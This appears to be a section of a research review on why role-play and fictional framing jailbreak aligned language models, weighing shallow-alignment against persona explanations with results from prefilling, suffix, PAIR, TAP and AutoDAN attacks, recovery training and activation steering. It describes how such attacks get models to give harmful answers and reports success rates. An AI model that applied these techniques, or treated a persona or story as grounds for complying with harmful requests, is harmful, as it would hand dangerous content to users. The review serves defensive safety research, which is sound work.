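The plain request distinguishes the shallow account from both forms of the persona account, because only the shallow account predicts that safety training will make no difference after a neutral opening. The smuggler's story distinguishes the strong form of the persona account from the weak one. If the aligned model were safer than its base model by the same proportion in both columns, the effect of safety training would extend past the opening but wouldn't depend on who was speaking, and both accounts would be wrong.

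## What training on recovery examples shows

If fictional framing gets harmful answers because safety training is shallow, deeper safety training should make it less effective. Qi and colleagues tested the general idea by training a model to break off partway through a harmful answer, then checking which attacks still worked. Other researchers have since repeated this training with more models and attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of such a model on prompts that rely only on fictional framing, so the evidence about fiction is indirect.

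### Teaching a model to break off

A developer makes a recovery example from a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a refusal r. The developer keeps only the first k tokens of h, appends r, and trains the model to write r given all the text before it. For a model that refuses questions about kettles, the response might read "Half a cup of white I can't help with descaling a kettle." Such text is incoherent, and ordinary safety data contains little or none of it.

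Qi and colleagues trained the model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term is the loss on the refusal, and the second is the loss on ordinary answers y′ to harmless requests x′. The weight α was 0.2. The first term counts only the refusal's tokens, so it doesn't train the model to write the harmful text that comes before them. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise the researchers picked k uniformly at random from 1 to 100.

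The training data included 256 sets of a request, a harmful response and a refusal. None of these requests appeared in the tests. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful responses. The training data also included harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, paired with the answers Llama-2-7B-Chat already gave. These were meant to keep the model's ordinary behaviour from changing.

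The training took only 160 steps, each using 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, to go through the safety data ten times. Meta hasn't released the data behind Llama-2's safety training, so the researchers had to add recovery examples to a finished model. They call this suboptimal and would prefer to include the examples from the start.

### Which attacks stopped working

The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

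| Attack | Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

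Prefilling lost more than 90% of its effect. The deepened model's predictions also differed much more from the base model's at later tokens of a harmful answer, as expected if the training had reached those positions. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate dropping from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

One attack samples many responses under varied settings and relies on one of them happening to begin without a refusal. A model that can still refuse after such an opening should resist this attack, and the model trained on recovery examples mostly did.

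The adversarial suffix lost less of its effect, about half on HEx-PHI and 71% on AdvBench. This may be partly because the researchers searched for new suffixes against each model and reported the three most successful of ten searches. A suffix also stays in the prompt, where it can affect every token of the response, including the point where the model would otherwise recover. A story can do the same, so the suffix results are a better guide to fiction than the prefilling results.

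Qi and colleagues didn't compare the deepened model with one given the same amount of extra training on ordinary refusals. Half their safety examples were ordinary refusals, so some of the improvement might have come from those. Lyu and colleagues later ran this comparison using the same 256 requests. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When they prefilled 50 harmful tokens, the first copy failed to refuse in 80.4% of tests and the second in 9.0%. The recovery examples therefore provided nearly all of the protection against prefilling. Nobody has published the same comparison for suffixes or sampling settings, where firmer refusals at the start of a response might explain more of the gain.

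Bach and colleagues retested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that it cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23.0% to 0.8%. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 51.0% to 1.6%. This was a much larger drop than Qi's group found, though the original model's rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43 points.

They also deepened models without any recovery examples. Their method penalises the tokens that the base model favours over the aligned model in harmful answers. At the same time, the model learns from a "teacher" whose predictions exaggerate the difference between the aligned and base models. This cut the success of prefilling on all four models they tried:

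| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. So a model can learn to give safer answers after a harmful opening without training on answers that suddenly turn into refusals. This makes it less likely that all such protection comes from a memorised switch to refusal, although Qwen-2.5 still gave harmful answers nearly half the time.

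### How far the protection reaches

A deepened model might have learned to refuse whenever it has written something harmful, or only when the harmful text is about as long as in training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the longest start in Qi's training. A deepened version of Gemma-2-9B refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the original refused at most 1.3% of the time. The training therefore had some effect beyond the lengths it covered, but much less than at 100 tokens, where the deepened model refused about 90% of the time.

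Lyu found that refusals declined similarly over a shorter range of prefill lengths. The copy of Llama-2 trained on recovery examples with 50-token harmful openings failed to refuse in 3.8% of tests after 25 prefilled tokens and 20.9% after 100. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.3% and 29.0%. Both research groups checked only the next 50 tokens for a refusal, so some of the responses counted as failures may have been harmless.

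Zhang and colleagues see a race in which developers train models to recover at a certain depth and attackers prefill past it. A story differs somewhat, because most of its early text may be harmless. If the woman in the kettle scene reveals her method at token 400, the model may need to recover from only a few tokens of harmful text. Recovery training would then help only if it works when harmful text begins late in a response.

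The most relevant test is Lyu's, which inserts harmful text partway through a refusal. One copy of the model was trained on recoveries in which the harmful text always came at the very start, and another was trained on ordinary refusals. The first copy failed to return to a refusal in 18.4% to 34.3% of tests, compared with 77% to 86% for the second. Much of what the first copy had learned therefore carried over to harmful text in a new place. The safe text before the insertion was a refusal rather than a fictional scene, but this probably didn't help much, since it gave the copy trained on ordinary refusals no advantage.

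### Training against harmful text at any position

To close the remaining gap, Lyu and colleagues trained a third copy of the model on harmful text inserted anywhere in a refusal. For each training example, they tried the same 50-token passage at 32 random positions and chose the one from which the model seemed least likely to recover. If τ is the request plus the response so far, they gave each position the score

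$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T_o}\log \pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) - \max_{r \in R}\frac{1}{|r|}\log \pi_\theta(r \mid \tau)$$

where h<sub>next</sub> is the next T<sub>o</sub> tokens of the harmful answer and R is a short list of stock refusal phrases. The first part measures how readily the model would continue the harmful answer, and the second how readily it would begin a refusal. Dividing by length allows a fair comparison between long and short texts. The researchers picked the position with the highest score and trained the model to refuse from there.

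With this training, Llama-2 failed to return to a refusal in only 2.7% to 5.9% of insertion tests. It failed in 6.5% to 21.2% of prefilling tests, about the same as the copy trained on ordinary recoveries. On Gemma-2-9B, this training worked much better than ordinary recovery training against insertions but somewhat worse against prefilling. Each kind of training seems to protect best against the kind of text it included, and only partly against others. No one has tested this protection on a harmful passage inside a story, and we shouldn't assume it would carry over fully.

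### Durability and refusals of harmless requests

Studies seem to disagree about whether the effects of recovery training last once a developer trains the model on something else. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both the original and the deepened Llama-2 on summaries of everyday dialogues. Afterwards, the original gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests and the deepened model to 2.1%. Bach and colleagues used a collection of general instructions and got 21.4% for the original and 4.4% for the deepened model. But Zhang and colleagues found that just 50 steps of training on Alpaca cut the deepened Gemma's refusal rate from 90% to 10%.

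The difference probably comes from what they measured. Qi's group tested plain requests after fine-tuning, and Bach's group appears to have done the same, whereas Zhang's group prefilled 100 harmful tokens. If so, the results are compatible, and a deepened model that is fine-tuned keeps refusing plain requests fairly well but soon loses its ability to stop partway through a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happens because ordinary instruction data favours smooth continuations, while recovery training rewards abrupt breaks. Harmless stories are also smooth continuations, so a developer who fine-tunes a deepened model on fiction might weaken the protection needed against harmful stories.

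Deliberate attacks also remain effective. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the deepened model on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original. When they trained it to answer harmful requests containing a trigger, it answered them 80.0% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the original.

A model that learns to break off harmful answers might also start refusing requests it should answer. Zhang and colleagues report that this happened with deepened Llama-2, but they found no sign of it with Gemma. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, deepened Gemma refused 12.8% of requests, compared with 14.0% for the original model. On seven tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, its refusal rate never rose by more than half a percentage point. These tests consist mostly of questions with short answers,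 so they don't show whether a deepened model would stop partway through a harmless crime novel when a character picks up a knife.

### Attacks that rewrite the request

The tests closest to fictional framing use automated attacks that rewrite a harmful request in natural language. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's response. TAP does the same but tries several revisions at once and drops the weak ones. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts and is named after a well-known handwritten prompt that casts the model as a character without restrictions. All three can produce role play or invented scenarios, but they also reword requests in other ways.

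Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks and an adversarial suffix on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, deepened | Gemma-2-9B, original | Gemma-2-9B, deepened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 72% | 34% | 56% | 18% |
| AutoDAN | 58% | 2% | 92% | 94% |
| PAIR | 18% | 6% | 70% | 60% |
| TAP | 40% | 6% | 88% | 78% |

AutoDAN worked equally well on both versions of Gemma, since its success rates of 92% and 94% differ by only one request out of 50. On a second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench, it succeeded 76% of the time on both versions. The success rates of PAIR and TAP fell by only about 10 percentage points on either set. On Llama-2, however, deepening nearly eliminated AutoDAN's success on AdvBench and cut it from 52% to 8% on JailbreakBench.

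The Gemma results are a problem for the strict shallow account. After training on recovery examples, Gemma refused about 90% of the time even when its response to a plain request already contained 100 tokens of a harmful answer. If the rewritten prompts had worked only by getting the response past its opening, the model should have stopped partway through most of its answers to them too. The prompts must also have affected what the model did later in the response.

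A change of character is only one possible explanation. All of Qi's recovery examples used plain requests. If Gemma's did too, the model may have learned to stop only when it could recognise a request as harmful. The rewritten prompts may also have led to milder answers, which gave the model less reason to stop. Zhang and colleagues count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so some of these answers may not have been harmful.

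The Gemma results also don't rule out shallowness as a cause of compliance in the original model. That model may have had two problems, either of which was enough for a rewritten prompt to succeed: it couldn't recover from a bad opening, and it didn't recognise the request as harmful. Recovery training would then fix the first problem without changing the success rate, because the second would remain.

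The Llama-2 results seem to support the shallow account much more strongly, but they have another possible explanation. Deepened Llama-2 also refused more harmless requests, so the training may have blocked AutoDAN by making the model more likely to refuse from the first word, rather than by teaching it to recover after it starts to comply. To tell the difference, researchers would need to record where in each response the refusal began. Refusals after a compliant opening would support the shallow account, while refusals at the first token would be little evidence about depth.

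Lyu and colleagues tested their own training method, which inserts harmful text at any position, on 200 requests from HarmBench. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it cut the success rate of PAIR from 7.5% (15 requests) to 1.0% (2), of TAP from 5.5% (11) to 1.0% (2), and of the suffix attack from 34.5% to 2.5%. These are good results, but the rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP, rarely succeeded even before the training. The researchers didn't test a model trained on ordinary recovery examples for comparison or report how often the new model refused harmless requests.

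Combining these figures with Zhang's would also be a mistake. AutoDAN succeeded on 0.5% of requests against the unmodified Llama-2 in Lyu's tests but 58% in Zhang's, so the two groups must have run or scored the attack very differently.

### Making the opening safer instead

A developer who accepts that the opening of a reply matters most could try to improve the opening instead of extending safety training further into the reply. *ShallowDefend* does this for attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Its models write a short assessment of what the user is trying to do before the decision line. Reinforcement learning rewards them either for the right decision or for a safe reply, as judged by another model.

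Averaged over five tests, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the first kind of reward and 92.9% with the second. Qwen3-8B's share rose from 46.1% to 93.4% and 87.6%, respectively. Asking for an assessment without training had much less effect, raising Llama's share to 66.3% at most. Training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to more than 20%, and Qwen's rose from 7.2% to 26.4% with the first kind of reward.

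The study shows that a model can resist many disguised requests without learning to stop partway through a reply, if it works out what the user wants before it starts. This fits the idea that deepened Gemma failed on rewritten prompts because it didn't recognise the requests. The study didn't include a model trained on recovery examples, so it can't show which approach works better.

The persona account also offers an explanation. The model writes its assessment before any character has spoken, presumably as the Assistant. If the user has asked for a smuggler's monologue, the Assistant then decides whether to write it. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could have the model write the same assessment in the smuggler's voice and see whether it still refused.

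### What recovery examples teach on the persona account

In Qi's recovery examples, every request is plain and every refusal comes in the Assistant's turn. If the strong persona account is right, this training might teach only the Assistant to stop partway through a harmful answer.

Recovery training might also work by weakening the model's inference about who is speaking. In the earlier calculation, prefilling "Half a cup of white vinegar" raised the probability of a careless speaker from 1% to 83%, because a careless speaker would begin that way half the time and a careful one only once in 1,000 responses. Suppose that, after seeing many harmful openings followed by a careful speaker's refusal, the model comes to expect a careful speaker to begin that way one time in ten. The same words would then raise the probability of a careless speaker only from 1% to about 5% (0.005 / (0.005 + 0.099)),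 and the model would usually refuse.

Now suppose the prompt asks for a smuggler's story, so the model starts with a 90% probability that the speaker is careless. After the same opening, that probability rises to about 98% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01)), even with recovery training. The training has made the opening weaker evidence of a careless speaker, but the prompt had already made one likely. On this account, recovery examples should work very well against prefilling and poorly against role play, even if they don't change how careless characters behave.

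The Gemma model trained on recovery examples fits this pattern, since it resisted prefilling but not AutoDAN, whose prompts are derived from role-play prompts. However, PAIR and TAP also kept most of their success, and they rely less on assigning the model a character. A failure to recognise reworded requests would explain all three results without assuming that the assigned character matters.

The Llama-2 result is harder for the strong persona account to explain. If only the Assistant had learned to recover, prompts derived from role play should have kept working, but AutoDAN's success rate fell from 58% to 2%. A defender of the account could reply that the Assistant had become more likely to decline the role in the first place. That reply again depends on whether the refusals came at the start of the response or after the character had begun to speak.

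Researchers could test the shallow account directly by giving a model trained on plain recovery examples a set of harmful requests framed as stories, some with a character who would give the information and some with only a narrator. They should run the same requests on a copy that had the same amount of training on ordinary refusals. They should also start some stories with a fixed harmless scene, so that neither copy could refuse at the first token. If the recovery-trained copy stopped before the disclosure much more often than the other, whether a character or the narrator was speaking, the shallow account would have passed its most demanding test so far. If it stopped when the narrator was speaking but continued when a character was, the persona account would explain the result better.

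## What happens inside models given role-play prompts

Researchers can also examine a model's activations while it reads a role-play prompt, without changing its training. If the prompt works by hiding the harm in a request, the activations should resemble those for a harmless request. If it works in some other way, the activations should still show signs of the harm even when the model complies. Three studies from 2026 tested this by measuring or editing activations, mostly in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

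### Refusal as a direction

Researchers usually calculate a direction in a model's activations by subtracting one average from another, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant Axis. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They found that the resulting refusal direction largely controlled whether chat models refused, since adding it made them refuse and removing it made them comply. Later researchers found that refusal involves several directions. Researchers calculate a persona direction the same way, but with two sets of prompts that give the model opposite character traits.

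However, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in two ways. They describe something dangerous, and the model is about to refuse them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens of the request carried information about harmfulness, while the tokens just after it carried information about refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal classification of the request as harmful.

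So a model may comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. This counts against the simplest explanation of why role-play prompts work, that the fictional framing keeps the model from detecting the harm. It doesn't favour either the shallow alignment account or the persona account over the other, since both allow a model to detect harm and comply anyway.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

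When Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions, the persona seemed to matter least. Adding it to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by only 12.4 percentage points, averaged over four models.

The full results for three of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) suggest a larger role for the persona. The last column of the table is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of responses that weren't refusals.

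| Parts added to the request | Refusals | Harmful answers | Harmful share of non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 63% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 66% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 54% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 75% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 66% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 85% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 86% |
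| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 84% |

A persona alone raised harmful compliance by 3.7 points, but adding one to the closing instructions raised it by a further 24.5 points, and adding one to the scenario by a further 31.2. The persona and scenario together raised compliance by 36.6 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps each pushes the model part of the way toward complying, and only both together push it far enough. Or they may remove two different obstacles. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from these figures whether a persona and a scenario work by the same mechanism.

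The last column allows a rough estimate of how much of the increase in harmful responses the strict shallow account could explain. Without a wrapper, 63% of the non-refusals were harmful. If the full wrapper had cut refusals to 4.4% and left that share unchanged, about 60% of responses would have been harmful, instead of the observed 80.2%. Fewer refusals would therefore account for about 70% of the increase. But the judges labelled whole responses, not openings, and the plain requests that the models answered were probably milder than the ones they refused.

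The closing instructions raised the share of non-refusals that were harmful by 11 to 33 percentage points in every combination. These instructions set the task and the form of the answer, so they do more than prompt its first words. The persona changed this share by at most 13 points and mostly reduced refusals. That reduction fits both the shallow alignment account and the persona account, since a model answering as a different character might also refuse less often.

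The persona's effect is also the least certain. Automated judges marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain. In the unlikely worst case, where all the uncertain and ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and closing instructions would still increase harmful compliance, but the persona's 12.4-point increase could become a 26.5-point decrease. The personas were also professionals, such as military officers and security analysts, so the results may not apply to a character like a smuggler in a story.

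### A signal that weakens before the response begins

To follow the harm signal through the prompt, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless request to match each harmful one in topic and form. They subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones. The result, which they call the harmful–benign contrast, shows how differently the model represents the two kinds of request. They measured it at the tokens of the request and at the assistant header, just before the response begins.

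If r is the contrast for plain requests and δ the contrast for the same requests in a wrapper, their score is essentially

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

If r is 10 units long and δ has the same length and direction, the score is 1. If δ keeps that direction but is only 2 units long, the score is 0.2. If δ is 10 units long but perpendicular to r, the score is 0.

The researchers then looked at requests that the models refused when asked plainly. On AdvBench, when a wrapper got the model to stop refusing, the score in the later layers was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the header. When the model kept refusing, the score at the header was 0.26 to 0.30. These ranges cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3-14B never refused a wrapped request, so it has no refusals to compare.

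The contrast at the header shrank to 17–29% of its length under plain prompts and turned by roughly 60 to 70 degrees. At the request, it kept 88–99% of its length and turned by about 35 degrees. The results were similar on HarmBench, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with role-play prompts generated automatically instead of written by hand.

The difference between 0.1 and 0.3 matters more here than the drop from 0.8. Even when a model went on refusing, its header had lost about 70% of the measured contrast, so a large drop alone doesn't produce compliance. Part of the difference between the request and the header arises because a token's activations in these models depend only on the text up to that point. Closing instructions after the request can therefore affect the header but not the request's own tokens.

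The lack of a system message in the wrapped requests could also have contributed, except in Gemma, which had no system message in either condition. Gemma's scores were similar to those of the other models: 0.80 at the request, 0.11 at the header when the refusal was lost, and 0.26 at the header when it survived.

A weaker signal at the header could simply mean that a refusal prefix is less likely, which would fit the shallow account. It could also fit the persona account, since the header may be where the model determines which character is about to speak. Measuring the signal can't distinguish between these accounts or show whether losing the signal causes compliance.

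### Restoring the signal

To test for a causal effect, the researchers added the missing part of the contrast back at the header and left the prompt unchanged. With the best settings, Llama then refused every request in the group that the wrappers had got it to answer, for all four wrappers and both collections. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. In Qwen3, restoration worked almost completely with some wrappers but raised refusals by only 0.2 points with one.

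These figures probably overstate the effect, because the researchers calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on, then reported the best of many settings. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

In a more careful test, they fixed the settings in advance and used a separate set of AdvBench requests, though most of these had appeared in earlier analyses of Llama. They shifted the activations at the header toward the average for prompts without one part of the wrapper, which should undo that part's effect. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points. In every row, the prompt included both the scenario and the closing instructions, and in the last row it also included a persona.

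| Part whose effect the edit should undo | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Closing instructions | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Persona | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

In most of these models, the persona had done little to make harmful answers more common, so the small numbers in the last row are weak evidence against the persona account. In both Qwen models, adding the persona to these prompts had made harmful answers less common. In Gemma, it had made them about 12 points more common, and the edit removed at least that much. An edit at the header could therefore reverse the persona's effect where that effect was clear.

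The edits that undid the scenario's effect also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. So the edits may have pushed the models toward refusing in general, rather than making them take the harm into account again.

In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Replacing the output of these heads at the header cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points, while replacing randomly chosen heads didn't have this effect. The researchers then tested whether the heads track the difference between acting out an activity and analysing it, which would have helped explain role play. The results varied between wordings of the same instruction, so the heads' function remains unclear.

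Although these edits act before the response begins, they don't necessarily support the shallow account, because every later token in these models can draw on the header through attention. An edit there could change the first word, or it could keep affecting the response hundreds of tokens later. Starting every response with the same neutral words, as in the test suggested for activation capping, would distinguish these possibilities.

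### Strengthening a compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, changed the persona without changing the prompt. They calculated a compliant persona direction from instructions telling a model to be compliant and instructions telling it the opposite. They then added this direction to the model's activations while it answered 313 plain harmful requests. In some runs they also removed the direction again, using

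$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, \hat{v} \rangle\, \hat{v}$$

where h is an activation and v̂ is the persona direction scaled to length 1. Whatever h was before, it has no component along v̂ afterwards.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B: refused | Llama-3.1-8B: incoherent | Qwen2.5-7B: refused | Qwen2.5-7B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% | 25.9% |
| Compliant persona strengthened | 1.6% | 56.2% | 31.9% | 38.0% |
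| Strengthened, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% | 26.5% |
| Strengthened, then removed slightly later | 85.9% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 11.5% |
| Strengthened, then a random direction removed slightly later | 1.6% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 37.4% |

Llama almost stopped refusing when the researchers strengthened the persona, but only 42.2% of its responses were coherent enough to count as getting past the refusal. An intervention that damages a model's writing may prevent refusals partly because it also damages the model's ability to write them.

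The return to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly cancelled the addition. Removing it slightly later is a better test, because other layers had already processed the altered activations. Refusals still rose to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when the researchers removed a random direction at the same point. This suggests that the model could still refuse after the change of persona, and that something along this direction was suppressing refusals.

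Zhong and Li conclude that the model produces an internal signal to refuse, but the compliant persona keeps that signal from reaching the output. They point out that strengthening the refusal direction at an early layer didn't bring refusals back in Llama, while strengthening it at later layers raised the refusal rate to as much as 65.5%. This is suggestive, but they made the early change before adding the persona and the late one after, so the order of the edits might explain the difference. The responses after the early change were also hard to judge, because one automated judge marked 98.1% of them as unsafe while another gave them an average harmfulness score of less than 1 out of 100.

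It is also unclear what this direction represents. Someone who tells a model to be compliant is asking for willingness to comply more than for a character, so we should expect the resulting direction to reduce refusals. Zhong and Li reply that it isn't simply the refusal direction reversed. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. This is a good reply, but even a modest overlap can matter when the push is large. At a cosine of −0.18, a push of 10 units along the persona direction also reduces the component along the refusal direction by 1.8 units.

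The compliant persona was also nearly independent of the Assistant Axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, so it doesn't seem to move the model away from the Assistant and toward another character. This fits the version of the persona account in which a prompt makes the Assistant itself more compliant, but not the version in which another character, such as a smuggler, replaces it. The study used no stories or role-play prompts, so it shows only that a persona-like change can suppress refusals, not that fiction produces such a change.

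### Strengthening refusal against three kinds of prompt

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) make the most direct comparison between fiction and an assigned persona in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text instead of using attention. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they strengthened the model's refusal direction throughout the response. They tested this on prompts meant to force an agreeable opening, prompts framed as fiction and prompts that assigned the model a persona, then repeated the comparison on two ordinary transformers. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this change.

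| Prompt | Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | 98.0% → 5.0% | 96.0% → 15.0% | 28.0% → 2.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% → 16.5% | 96.5% → 81.5% | 19.5% → 1.0% |
| Assigned persona | 81.5% → 30.0% | 63.5% → 78.0% | 0.5% → 0.0% |

In Falcon-Mamba, strengthening refusal worked well against forced openings and fairly well against fiction, but the model still complied with 30% of requests when assigned a persona. In Mistral, it helped only slightly against fiction, and persona prompts became more effective. Llama rarely complied with persona prompts to begin with, so we can't learn much about them from its results.

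After the correction, 169 of Falcon-Mamba's 200 responses to persona prompts opened with a disclaimer typical of refusals, compared with 13 before it. But in 28 cases the model then explicitly changed course and complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona in the prompt keeps drawing the model back toward the harmful answer as it writes. About 60 of the 200 responses were harmful, so this pattern might account for up to half of them.

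This is a problem for the strict shallow account. If a role-play prompt worked only by preventing a refusal at the start, starting the response with something like a refusal should have kept the rest of it safe. The openings were arguably weak, since a model can disclaim support for crime and still help. The researchers had also induced them artificially. Even so, the prompt evidently kept affecting the response after its opening.

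Another of their models, RWKV-6, did something similar when given plain requests with no persona. After the researchers removed its refusal direction, it often apologised and then complied or repeated itself. A program that looked for refusal phrases near the start of each response counted 28.3% of the responses as successful attacks, while a judge that read the whole response counted 54.7%.

### A second correction for the persona

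Bosco and Srinivasan then calculated the direction in which the persona wrapper shifted the activations for harmful prompts, and suppressed that direction as well. In Falcon-Mamba, with the corrections applied at a single layer, the attack success rate was 38.0% when they only strengthened refusal, 79.5% when they only suppressed the persona, and 17.5% when they did both. In Mistral, with a different persona prompt, the corresponding rates were 77.0%, 96.0% and 5.0%. Suppressing the persona barely helped by itself, but it made strengthening refusal much more effective.

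We might expect this if, as the persona account holds, the role-play prompt brings in another speaker who keeps influencing the response. But this persona direction contains everything the wrapper adds to a prompt, including its style and any instructions about how to answer, so suppressing it may have weakened one of those rather than that speaker's influence.

The name also covers different things in different studies. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for Zhong and Li's compliant persona pointed slightly away from refusal, with a cosine of −0.18. Bosco and Srinivasan's directions for role-play wrappers pointed partly toward refusal in the same model's main stream of activations, with cosines from 0.52 to 0.65. Besides assigning a character, a role-play jailbreak probably makes a prompt look more suspicious, which an instruction to be compliant needn't do. We shouldn't treat the two studies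 as measuring the same internal change.

The second correction didn't work on every model. In RWKV-6, suppressing the persona raised the attack success rate from 19.0% to 77.5%, and combining it with stronger refusal still left the rate at 57.0%. The persona prompts never worked on the hybrid model Zamba2, but the combined intervention raised its attack success rate from zero to 8.3%.

These responses were also short, at 64 tokens. When the researchers let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, the corrected model gave harmful answers to 55.0% of the persona prompts, though fewer than a quarter of its responses were coherent. They didn't report a matching figure for fiction in that test. Without the correction, 87% of the 64-token responses to fictional prompts were harmful, so these prompts evidently led to harmful content quickly. The results might be quite different for a story that builds slowly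 to a disclosure.

### Do stories and assigned characters work differently?

The Falcon-Mamba results suggest a compromise between the two accounts, in which stories might work mainly by changing how a response opens, and assigned characters by changing who is speaking. This is plausible because the Assistant can write a story as its author, whereas an instruction to be a smuggler asks it to speak as someone else. If both accounts are right about different prompts, we may learn little about fiction from experiments on role play.

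The evidence for this division is thin, though. In Falcon-Mamba, fiction still succeeded on 16.5% of requests after the correction, compared with 5.0% for forced openings, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Stories therefore seem to do something that a forced opening doesn't. In the same model, strengthening refusal alone cut the success rate of a second, stronger persona prompt from 98.0% to 11.0%, so that prompt was easier to correct than fiction. In Mistral, the correction worked only slightly better against fiction than against the assigned persona. The particular prompts and models seem to matter at least as much as whether a prompt uses fiction or a persona.

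Because the correction acted throughout the response, its success against a story prompt also doesn't show that the prompt had worked by changing the response's first words. Stronger refusal might equally have stopped the model later, when it reached the harmful part.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results from eight combinations don't give the division much support either. Personas and scenarios both mostly made refusals rarer. If a persona worked mainly by changing the speaker throughout the response, we might expect it to make the responses that weren't refusals more harmful, while a scenario would mainly make refusals rarer. However, scenarios about military work aren't stories, and they also suggest a kind of speaker.

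A better test would present the same harmful requests in two forms, as stories told by a narrator and as plain questions to an assigned character. In some runs, researchers would replace the usual opening of the response with neutral words that suit both forms. In others, they would keep the usual opening and suppress the persona direction only after it. If the new opening protected mainly against the stories and the later suppression mainly against the characters, the two kinds of prompt would work through different mechanisms. The behavioural results described here come from aligned models, so the test should also include base models to show how much of each difference comes from safety training.

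## The assistant header: the start of a turn or the name of a speaker

The assistant header marks the start of a new turn and identifies the Assistant as the speaker. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play prompts weaken the signal of harm at this header. The shallow account depends on the header's position, since developers train refusals at the start of a turn, while the persona account depends on the header naming the speaker. Experiments on the header should help us choose between the accounts, but so far they have changed the turn boundary and the speaker together.

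### Inserting the header partway through a response

Zhang and colleagues developed header insertion, a defence that doesn't change the model's weights. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation so far, adds the assistant header to the end of the copy, and has the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and stops the original response. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original response continues.

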